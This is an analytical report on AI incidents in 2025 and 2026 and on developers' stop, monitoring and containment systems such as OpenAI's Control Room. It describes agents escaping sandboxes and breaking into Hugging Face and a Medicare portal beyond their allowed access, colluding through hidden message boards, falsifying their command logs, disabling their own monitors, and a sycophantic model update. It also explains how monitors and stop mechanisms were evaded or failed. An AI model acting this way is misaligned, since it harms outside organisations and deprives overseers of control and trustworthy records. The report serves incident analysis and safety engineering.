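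## Incident reports: what the safeguards did when they were needed

Unlike most controlled tests, real incidents involve the people who have to notice a problem and decide what to do about it. In three of the six cases below, from 2025 and 2026, people already had a warning and carried on.

### An update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could affect their mental health.

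The safeguard here was testing before release, and it did produce a warning. Roth reports in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* that some expert testers had found the model "slightly off" and that OpenAI released it anyway. It is hard to justify delaying a release on an impression like that. A test that scores flattery would at least give people who want a delay a number to cite.

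OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, after three days, and published a full explanation on May 2. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a quick rollback came after many conversations. The rollback restored the earlier model but could not undo anything people had done on the updated model's advice. Still, this was the smoothest rollback of the six cases. OpenAI hosted the model, had the previous version ready, and agreed with its critics that the update was a mistake.

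### The suspension of Fable 5

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a stranger case because its developer, Anthropic, did not think anything needed stopping. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its classifiers and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Amazon reported this to US officials on the evening of June 11, two days after the launch, and at least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

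The US government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access. Officials first spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. Anthropic left both models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Axios reports that the White House sent it. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The Department of Commerce later lifted the controls.

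Once there was a binding order, Anthropic took a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people offline in under five hours, even though it disagreed with the order. Deciding whether to do so had taken most of a day, and people still dispute the decision. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and saw the Amazon report, told Axios that the response was out of line with what the researchers had found. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by dismissing the finding when it could have fixed the problem or paused access.

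Anthropic has the better evidence on the technical point, although it ran the comparison itself. But the government source was complaining about Anthropic's conduct, and showing that the finding was minor doesn't fully answer that complaint. Officials had a day to decide and may have wanted more than the developer's word.

The controls lasted 18 days. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic doesn't do these things.

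Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Customers therefore face continuing inconvenience from the fix for a gap that Anthropic considered minor. The company has since begun drafting a common severity scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If the scale had existed in June, the two sides might have agreed more quickly on whether this bypass mattered.

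### The long-running model inside OpenAI

The model whose access OpenAI paused and later restored was never released to customers, but it did publish some of its work. OpenAI had it compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The contest's instructions were to submit results to a public code repository, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model got around it after about an hour. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

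OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of the six while another company was evaluating the model. The leaked idea was harmless, but a trade secret would have spread in the same way.

OpenAI noticed this and other failures because it had limited the model's use and was monitoring it. It gives no dates for the pause, so outsiders can't tell how long the unwanted behaviour went on before someone acted. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of past sessions with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One of the misses was a command to end every process the model had permission to end. It timed out before it ran, so the low rating seems to reflect the actual outcome more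 than the harm the command could have done.

OpenAI published this account on July 20 and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access. On the same day, its security staff were working out that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in didn't contradict OpenAI's assurance, which covered the internal use of one model and not the test runs behind the attack. But a reader could easily have taken it as reassurance about the whole company.

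### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents in those test runs were taking ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company had turned off its cyber classifiers and other production safeguards for the test. The remaining safeguards were the sandbox, the network controls and the security monitoring.

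Fortune (2026) describes the monitoring as inadequate, since OpenAI learned of the breach a week late. For the days of the attack itself this is fair. But the weeks before it look different, because OpenAI's timeline contains several warnings that reached people:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.
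- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, a further alert led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

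The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant the messages between agents were. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. Better detection would have helped later, but in June someone who had the relevant facts decided to let the run continue. That decision was harder to fault at the time, because cybersecurity tests are supposed to produce port scanning, and staff learn to discount alerts that fire during normal work.

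The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. Hugging Face's own AI was integral to detecting the breach, Scientific American reports, and the company cut off access on July 13. Hugging Face's daily totals add up to 17,613 recorded actions, according to Dubach. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had affected its data.

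OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack a week after Hugging Face had ended it, while investigating aginst activity that had played no part in the attack. On July 19, an alert pointed to this activity inside OpenAI's research systems, where agents had gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, contacted the company and learned that it had already replaced some of them. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs that day and told the public on July 21.

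The models kept running after the tests stopped. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By July 23, OpenAI's teams reported that they had shut down all workloads using the research model's family. On July 25 the company ended all training and inference on that model and its derivatives. On July 29, nine days after the first halt, staff found and shut down one more version from the family. A developer can only shut down the copies it knows about, so one with many experiments running needs an up-to-date inventory at least as much as a fast off switch.

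### What METR's investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

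OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. These were a small share of the agents, but they did not act independently. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents sampled at random had at some point worked on tasks that came from it directly or indirectly. This undermines a common way of estimating risk, which treats each agent's attempt as separate, because at Hugging Face hundreds of agents could soon use what one had discovered.

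METR and OpenAI give different accounts of the motive. OpenAI's report describes agents looking for the test's solutions online. METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but assumed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the answers would have passed. If that's right, hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems because they guessed wrong about how a test was scored. Their written reasoning also shows that they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

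OpenAI and METR agree more closely about what started the trouble. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and some of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join in.

A second disagreement matters more for monitoring. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own commands, always on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two may be describing different logs. If they mean the same logs, an automated monitor that relies on such transcripts may sometimes be reviewing actions that never happened.

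METR says it had so much data that it had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable", and that its datasets missed some of the activity. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR also acknowledges that its judgement calls in drafting were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

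The investigation's largest gap is that it concentrated on July 7 to 13 and did not cover OpenAI's response. It is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did, but OpenAI's own account is the only evidence of why staff let the June run continue.

### The Medicare portal

On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that delivers the country's health and social payments. The agent opened public and private files. According to the Romanian outlet Mediafax, Australian authorities said the agent did not access anyone's personal data and that the portal does not handle medical records or individual payments.

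Whatever monitoring covered the agent did not lead anyone to act at the time. OpenAI discovered the access 54 days later, on August 11, while reviewing its models' past activity. It informed the Australian government on September 10, after another 30 days. Better monitoring could shorten only the delay before discovery.

Australians then heard about the breach from their prime minister, Anthony Albanese, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. The direct harm seems to have been small. The month of silence probably hurt OpenAI's reputation more than the access itself, because the company can't easily blame the silence on a machine.

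### The training run of September 20

By September, OpenAI's monitoring had become much faster. On September 20, an agent in a training run contacted a public chatbot outside its permitted network while trying to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. The monitor raised an alert within about 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. According to Tom's Hardware, the automatic stop then failed completely, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand.

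Mediafax, summarising OpenAI's own report on the incident, gives the same times and reports that the delay led OpenAI to revise its procedures for intervening. It mentions no failure of an automatic stop, so the reason for the delay is less well established than the times.

Even a broken switch would not explain the whole delay, because a person knew about the problem almost from the start. If this alert was in the top-priority class, staff exceeded the 30-minute limit in OpenAI's August rule by about two hours. But it may have been rated lower. OpenAI found other cases of agents reaching outside services in the same way, and its monitor had rated the severity of some of them too low. Reviewers had also misread some alerts. When an agent had failed to find the information it was looking for, they concluded that it had not got out.

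If the automatic stop did fail, it failed open, meaning the activity carried on without the safeguard. A fail-closed version would have ended the run when the stop broke, but some training runs would have been lost to such faults. OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models, which must have cost far more than losing a few runs.

In October, OpenAI disclosed two more cases of agents disabling or weakening their own monitoring during internal coding work and said it had no satisfying explanation yet, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

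### Where the time went

| Case | Began | Noticed | Stopped | Those affected told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | April 25, 2025 | By April 28 | Rollback began April 28 | Full explanation May 2 |
| Fable 5 bypass | After launch on June 9, 2026 | Amazon alerted officials June 11 | Users lost access about 10 p.m., June 12 | Public statement June 12 |
| Long-running model | No date published | During monitored internal use | No date published | Public account July 20, 2026 |
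| Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | August 11 | No stop reported | September 10 |
| Hugging Face attack | July 11, 2026 | Hugging Face by July 13, OpenAI July 20 | Hugging Face cut access July 13, OpenAI ended the tests July 20 | Hugging Face July 20, public July 21 |
| Training run | September 20, 2026 | After about 15 minutes | By hand, about 2.5 hours after a person acknowledged the alert | Public report in late September |

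In its summary of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concludes that safeguards must work at the speed of the agents. The September run shows that the company had cut the time it took to notice a problem from a week to 15 minutes, but had not made similar progress in responding. A monitor that reports in 15 minutes is much less useful if the response takes ten times as long.

The last column is less reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI tells the owner of an affected system sooner when outsiders already know about the incident. It told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, but by then the attack was public and the police had a report of it. The owner of the Medicare portal waited a month to be told, and in that case nobody outside the company knew. Two cases are too few to prove a habit, though a third from the same summer, which outside researchers uncovered, also fits.

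Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a German programming wiki as a private message board for roughly two months, trading tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. A group of researchers called the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The group published its findings on September 4. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

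### Test incidents at Anthropic and Google

OpenAI has disclosed the most, but Anthropic and Google have also disclosed incidents. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs where Claude could reach the internet and found three break-ins at real companies. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given it to them. The company therefore attributes these cases more to operational failure than to the models' behaviour. Google has confirmed that its Gemini models hacked three companies earlier in 2026, but without a count of the runs, we can't calculate a rate to compare with Anthropic's.

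Anthropic's figures work out to one break-in per 47,000 runs. With only three events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. Even this range assumes that the runs were independent, and runs with the same faulty set-up are not. By contrast, agents in AISI's July evaluation acted out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs.

The frequency depends heavily on what the agents are doing, so neither number is a general rate for frontier models. In two tests of Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards, where the model could not complete the task without leaving its sandbox, it tried to escape or tamper with the sandbox in 1.5% of runs, or about 1 in 67. That figure counts attempts, not successful break-ins, so it isn't comparable with the 1 in 47,000. But it fits OpenAI's finding that problems are concentrated in impossible tasks. Checking that a task can be solved before giving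 it to thousands of agents looks like one of the less demanding safeguards available, although OpenAI notes that this is difficult at the scale of its training runs.

### Bad engineering or misbehaving models?

Gary McGraw, a veteran security researcher who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, blames the Hugging Face attack on poor engineering and calls the sandbox "very badly engineered" (The Indian Express, 2026). He objects to companies describing their models as escaping or lying, because he thinks any harm results from how people built and deployed them.

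OpenAI attributes the attack to misaligned behaviour in an unusual situation, in which very persistent models met impossible tasks and then received messages from other agents that drew them off course. It accepts that its security controls needed strengthening, but also attributes the attack partly to what the models had learned. In one of the research model's training runs, out-of-bounds probing became more common as training went on, and OpenAI found cases where the training had rewarded it.

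Much of OpenAI's timeline supports McGraw. The company ran its most capable models with several safeguards off, in an environment where supposedly isolated agents shared a service, and restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over that service. The problem is clear without any theory of how language models work internally. The agent also doesn't sound out of control in the description from Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account. He told Fortune (2026) that it "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

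A bad sandbox explains why the attack was possible, but not why some models attempt such things and others don't. In AISI's July evaluation, five of the seven models stayed in bounds, though all seven had the same network access. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software from its coding product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and nobody else has repeated them, but a hundredfold drop is large enough to take seriously.

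McGraw could answer that prompts and training rewards are engineering too. That seems right, and it removes most of the disagreement about causes, but a disagreement about the remedy remains. The September run is evidence against the view that the sandbox was the whole problem and that a developer with a proper one can go back to full speed. OpenAI had been tightening its network controls since July, and an agent still got out. Even if that was a second badly built sandbox, a developer that needs a perfect one for every new model is in a weak position, especially when each model is better at finding flaws than the one before. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot", which is compatible with McGraw's view of who was responsible.

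McGraw also dismisses placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which he compares to asking members of a cult to report on it. METR's work at OpenAI is a partial counterexample. The investigators depended on the company for access and let it review their text, yet they published findings that contradict its account of the motive and are hard to reconcile with its assurance about the logs. McGraw prefers mandatory disclosure of training data and testing methods. That would not have replaced the transcripts the investigators read, though it might have shown outsiders earlier that the tests were running with safeguards off.

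### Near misses and missing denominators

Incident reports cover only the incidents that someone noticed. OpenAI discovered the Medicare case only because it went back through old records. Mediafax reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or otherwise affected their systems, and that it expects the review to take months. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI also found 53 instances in which images supplied by users had ended up on image-hosting sites. A developer that has searched its records less thoroughly will appear to have a better history than OpenAI, whether or not its models behave better.

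Totals also depend on how an incident is defined. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reports that tens of thousands of incidents are under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic, including failed attempts and many that did no harm. Both figures could be accurate. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, which would at least make the counts comparable.

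Even a complete list of incidents would leave out the occasions when a safeguard worked. OpenAI's report mentions a few in passing, and they are on record only because investigators were reconstructing a serious incident. In May an agent tried and failed to reach the internet, and on July 9 the network controls blocked another agent, which then found a different route.

Without a count of the attempts that safeguards block, no one can work out how often the safeguards fail. For example, Claude broke into outside systems three times in 141,006 of Anthropic's runs. If it tried 30 times, the safeguards failed one time in ten, which should alarm Anthropic, but if it tried 3,000 times, they failed only one time in a thousand. Developers could make this rate known by publishing the number of blocked attempts alongside the number of breaches, since a monitor that flags attempts can also count them.

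## Developers' accounts of the stop and containment systems they have built

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. Seven weeks earlier, a training run had continued for two and a half hours after its alert. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a service that tracks every research job that uses a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

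### How Control Room stops a job

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how three pieces of software work together: the research job, the inference engine that runs the model, and Control Room.

1. When a researcher starts a job, its code asks Control Room for a unique identifier.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission, and produces output only if it does.
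4. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitor sends Control Room an order with that identifier. Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engine refuses its later requests.

A job can use several models and many engines. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the stop order applies to all those under the same identifier, so nobody has to find each one separately.

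The 35-second delay is a maximum, and OpenAI attributes it to a caching layer, which stores recent answers so that software can reuse them instead of requesting them again. OpenAI uses a cache because of the volume of requests, but this means a job can keep using a stored permission for a short time after somebody has revoked it. The company is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

OpenAI put the check in the inference layer because it considers the research code a poor place for a critical safeguard. Many teams write that code and change it often, and any of them could introduce a bug that breaks a stop function. The inference layer has far fewer code paths, and they are much more alike.

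An agent can't choose its next action without output from its model, so stopping it this way doesn't depend on whether training has made it comply with requests to stop. Some models in ShutdownMod ignored such requests, but an agent can't ignore the engine blocking its output. The engine itself can still be faulty. The design also meets the Singapore Consensus's requirement that a stop mechanism sit outside the agent's reasoning loop.

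Registration also helps staff find running copies of a model. In July, nine days after stopping the tests, OpenAI found another running version of the model family behind the Hugging Face attack. If every job needs an identifier to get any output, staff have a list of jobs to search. The list is complete only if every inference engine enforces this requirement, and CIOL reports that OpenAI continuously uses automated checks and agents to look for engines that don't.

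### When Control Room itself breaks

Control Room is fail-closed, so an engine that gets no response from it refuses the request, whether the cause is a technical fault or deliberate interference. An agent that disabled Control Room would therefore cut off its own model along with everyone else's. At the time of the announcement, this already applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI expected to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days.

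One drawback is that a fault in Control Room now interrupts research across OpenAI. If the service were unavailable for 0.1% of the year, the affected jobs would lose almost nine hours of output. That loss seems small compared with the pauses of 2026, but it gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep the service running, and the company says it built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail. Another drawback is that a team with a deadline will want an exemption when the permission service is broken, and a stop order may not reach an exempt engine.

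Failing closed protects against the loss of Control Room, but a job that the monitor misses and nobody else flags keeps its permission. Head Topics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese summary of a later OpenAI post, describes a case at the company in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack. The agent applied this to its monitor's notifications too, and disabled a security alert. It may have been trying to follow instructions, but the effect on the people waiting for the alert was the same as sabotage. One remedy would be to make the monitor fail closed too, so that a job loses its permission when its monitor stops reporting.

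### What a stop order leaves running

Control Room cuts an agent off from its model, which is the only one it performs of the three actions that the NCSC's interim guidance of August 2026 lists for shutting down an agent. CIOL notes that the research process may keep running. Staff have to end that process and close its network access separately.

How much this matters depends on what the agent had already started. If it was deciding each step as it went, its activity ends almost at once, but if it had started a program that copies files between servers, the copying continues. Somebody still has to end that program or close its network connection, and the 35 seconds does not include the time that takes.

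Control Room also can't undo an agent's actions, such as by recalling a message, restoring a deleted record or withdrawing a password that the agent has passed on. Of the abilities that the Singapore Consensus recommends for operators, Control Room provides stopping and pausing but not redirecting or reversing.

It doesn't cover ChatGPT or OpenAI's other public products either. OpenAI says those run on more centralised infrastructure, which already has ways to take a model offline, and that research had the greater need. That fits the 2026 record, since the Hugging Face attack and the September run both began in research. It is less clear whether the Medicare case belongs to research or to products, but nobody noticed the agent for 54 days, so it would have kept its permission under either arrangement.

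### The September run, timed again

OpenAI has now confirmed that the September 20 run "did not stop automatically as expected, leading to confusion," according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Earlier press accounts had left this uncertain. Staff were unsure whether the run should have been stopped at all. They may have assumed that it was safe because the system normally stops dangerous runs by itself and this one was still going.

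The table compares the actual timing with three alternatives. OpenAI's August rule gives staff 30 minutes to disprove an alert, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether that time starts when the system pages them or when someone acknowledges the page, so the table includes both. For scale, the last column applies the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, in which agents took 17,613 recorded actions over about three days, or roughly four a minute.

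| Case | Minutes to the alert | Minutes to acknowledgement | Further minutes until output ends | Total | Actions at the Hugging Face pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 20 as it happened | 15 | 3 | about 150 | about 168 | 680 |
| August rule, timed from acknowledgement, then Control Room | 15 | 3 | 30.6 | about 49 | 200 |
| August rule, timed from the page, then Control Room | 15 | 3 | 27.6 | about 46 | 190 |
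| Monitor orders the stop through Control Room | 15 | not needed | 0.6 | about 16 | 60 |

These figures are approximate. CIOL puts the alert at 12 minutes and counts the two and a half hours from then, which would take a few minutes off the first total. The pace of an attack also varies a great deal from hour to hour.

Control Room's own 35-second delay is about 1% of the 49 minutes. Eliminating it would prevent about two actions at the Hugging Face pace. Following the 30-minute rule, which OpenAI had published a month before the September run, would shorten the delay much more. If the rule didn't apply because the monitor had rated the alert too low, a faster halt would not fix that.

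Control Room gives monitors a standard way to stop a run that doesn't depend on the run's own code. Before, they had to rely on machinery that failed at least once. The last row of the table is possible only because of this change. However, CIOL points out that OpenAI hasn't established that Control Room alone would have prevented the earlier incidents.

### Whether the monitor should give the order

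OpenAI lets its monitors trigger a stop directly when the activity looks serious enough. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company's guidelines for RL training, published on September 29, also recommend an alert system that pages a person and automatically pauses the run. The guidelines call for live monitoring with high recall, meaning it should catch nearly all misbehaviour even if it raises more false alarms.

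False alarms are the main argument against automatic stops, because serious misbehaviour is rare. Take a monitor that reviews a million sessions, ten of which contain a serious violation. If it catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand, it raises about 1,000 false alarms and 9 or 10 genuine ones. A laboratory that stopped a job at every alarm would be wrong 99% of the time. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its own.)

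Developers deal with this by checking in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before a person is involved: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the reviewer model examines the model's reasoning and tool use, while the investigative agent can read the whole transcript to understand a sequence of actions.

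In the example, a second layer that dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the genuine ones would leave about 10 false alarms and 9 genuine ones, so roughly half of the stops would be justified. However, the two layers together would catch 90% of violations instead of 95%. These figures assume that the two layers fail independently.

Whether to pause first and investigate afterwards then depends on the stakes. Let *q* be the share of alerts that are genuine, *H* the average harm that a genuinely dangerous job does while staff check the alert, and *C* the cost of leaving a harmless job idle for the same time. Pausing first is better when

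*qH* > (1 − *q*)*C*.

If half the alerts are genuine, pausing first is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent exceeds the loss from half an hour's idleness. If one in a hundred is genuine, the harm has to exceed 99 times that loss. For an agent that may be breaking into another company, pausing first seems right even if a fairly small share of alerts is genuine. The August rule instead lets the activity continue during the check, which makes more sense when the monitor's owner doesn't yet trust its false-alarm rate.

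OpenAI says it uses a different arrangement for its own employees' long-running sessions. A monitor reviews the whole course of a session, pauses it when something looks wrong and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. Having the user decide is quick, and the user knows what the model was supposed to be doing, but the user is also the person who most wants the task finished. OpenAI made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less, but has not published how often it interrupted before or after.

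Monitoring also has to cover the activity it is meant to catch. In August, OpenAI required it for all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. By November, it covered frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) tested the monitoring as it stood on July 21. They found several new weaknesses but did not evaluate the changes then in progress.

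Some of the monitoring works only as long as models write down what they intend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes, for example, that a model is much easier to monitor if it states in its reasoning that it means to cheat. The September guidelines therefore advise that the automated graders that assign rewards in training should not see the model's reasoning. If they did, training could teach the model to write harmless-looking reasoning while behaving as before. Withholding the reasoning from graders helps the developer detect bad intentions, but gives up a chance to correct them directly.

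### Keeping models off the internet during training

A stop mechanism matters less if the agent can't reach anything important. Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused every run on its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or reach the internet through its tools. It soon restored a restricted way to run code. Then it reviewed the jobs one by one, letting some resume under the new controls and holding others until staff had changed them.

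OpenAI has since concluded that the responsible course is to train frontier models without live internet access. Its November account describes three barriers. A sandbox restricts what the model is allowed to do, a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) separates the job from the underlying hardware, and a perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. This setup is close to the strict end of the NCSC's four-level scale of network access.

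OpenAI had said in August that no single compromise should open a path to the internet, but on September 20 one configuration error gave an agent limited internet access. Either that run had not yet moved to the new design, or the design did not work as promised. The first explanation is quite possible, because OpenAI had described the controls as partly in place. Either way, OpenAI had announced the safeguard before it could rely on it everywhere. Training resumed on October 1 with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report.

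OpenAI continuously has teams of its strongest models look for further gaps by trying to get out, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. The September guidelines extend such tests to every service a model can reach during training, including stored copies of web pages. Successful attacks are more useful than failed ones, because staff can close the gap before a model finds it during training. Failed attacks are reassuring only about models of the same ability. A developer that releases a stronger model every few months therefore has to repeat the tests each time, preferably with an early version of the new model as the attacker, as the guidelines suggest (after a safety analysis).

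Isolating a model from the live internet during training postpones part of the risk, because most customers want agents that use the internet and the model will first use it in deployment. The developer has to use the time before then to find out how the model behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises when employees begin using a model, because they can give it wider internet access as well as access to Slack, code and internal infrastructure. At that stage the company relies more on the model's training, on controls in the surrounding system and on live monitoring, particularly for models that bypass restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised places.

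### Safety cases before a run begins

Raj and CIOL both report that, as part of the Control Room arrangement, OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. If Control Room refuses an identifier to any job without an approved safety case, the requirement is a technical control, because the job could get no output. The requirement is closer to paperwork if researchers only have to record that a safety case exists.

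The September guidelines give the best idea of what a safety case should contain. They cover what the training rewards and how the developer contains and monitors the model. On rewards, they recommend cleaning up training tasks that a model can win by cheating, having both agents and people check the data, and penalising models that try to cheat. This advice follows directly from OpenAI's finding in July that training had sometimes rewarded the out-of-bounds probing that preceded the attack. The guidelines also recommend that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a threshold above which the work can't proceed. Such a threshold is sensible even though nobody can measure recognition precisely.

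The guidelines recommend storing transcripts where nobody can change them afterwards, which would protect an investigation from edits by agents or careless staff. This wouldn't fully solve the problem METR found, that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own commands, because secure storage would preserve the false entries too. For that, the developer needs a record made by the operating system or the network rather than the agent.

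OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. An aircraft manufacturer can test one wing to destruction and rely on the next to behave the same way, but a model's behaviour can change with further training or a different prompt. It also changed when OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the software from its coding product.

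Even a rough safety case might have helped in July. It would have had to state that the cyber classifiers were off and that the sandbox was the main protection, and explain why supposedly isolated agents could safely share a service. A reviewer could have asked about the sharing and learned that, by early July, agents had already taken control of a shared service. But somebody would have had to reopen the case when the facts changed. Those facts were available when OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, so a safety case that staff approved once and then filed would probably have made no difference.

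Beyond individual jobs, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the board committee that Zico Kolter leads may oversee them. The guidelines on safety cases cover only RL training, not those later stages.

### Replaying the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring on the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If the decision to stop them had taken another half hour and the halt itself 35 seconds, OpenAI could have stopped the agents more than 29 hours before the breach.

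The result is encouraging but proves little. One success in one trial is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 95%. The trial also wasn't independent, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to this attack. The people who designed the monitoring knew what the attack looked like, so it should be expected to catch it.

A monitor can also pass such a test by being too sensitive. One that raised an alert for every agent would have caught the attack even sooner but would be useless in practice. Readers would need to know how many alerts the same settings produce on a normal day to interpret the 30-minute figure.

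The replay also leaves out the staff who have to respond. Thirty hours' notice is plenty if someone acts on it, but staff had two weeks' warning before the real attack and let the tests continue.

Earlier in the summer, OpenAI replayed the long-running model's sessions by running the model again in reconstructed surroundings. The model didn't always attempt the same misbehaviour, which OpenAI attributes to randomness and imperfect reconstruction. When a repeated session goes well, it can therefore be hard to know whether a safeguard worked or the model didn't attempt the misbehaviour. Replaying a fixed record avoids this problem, but it can't show how agents might have changed course once a safeguard blocked part of their activity.

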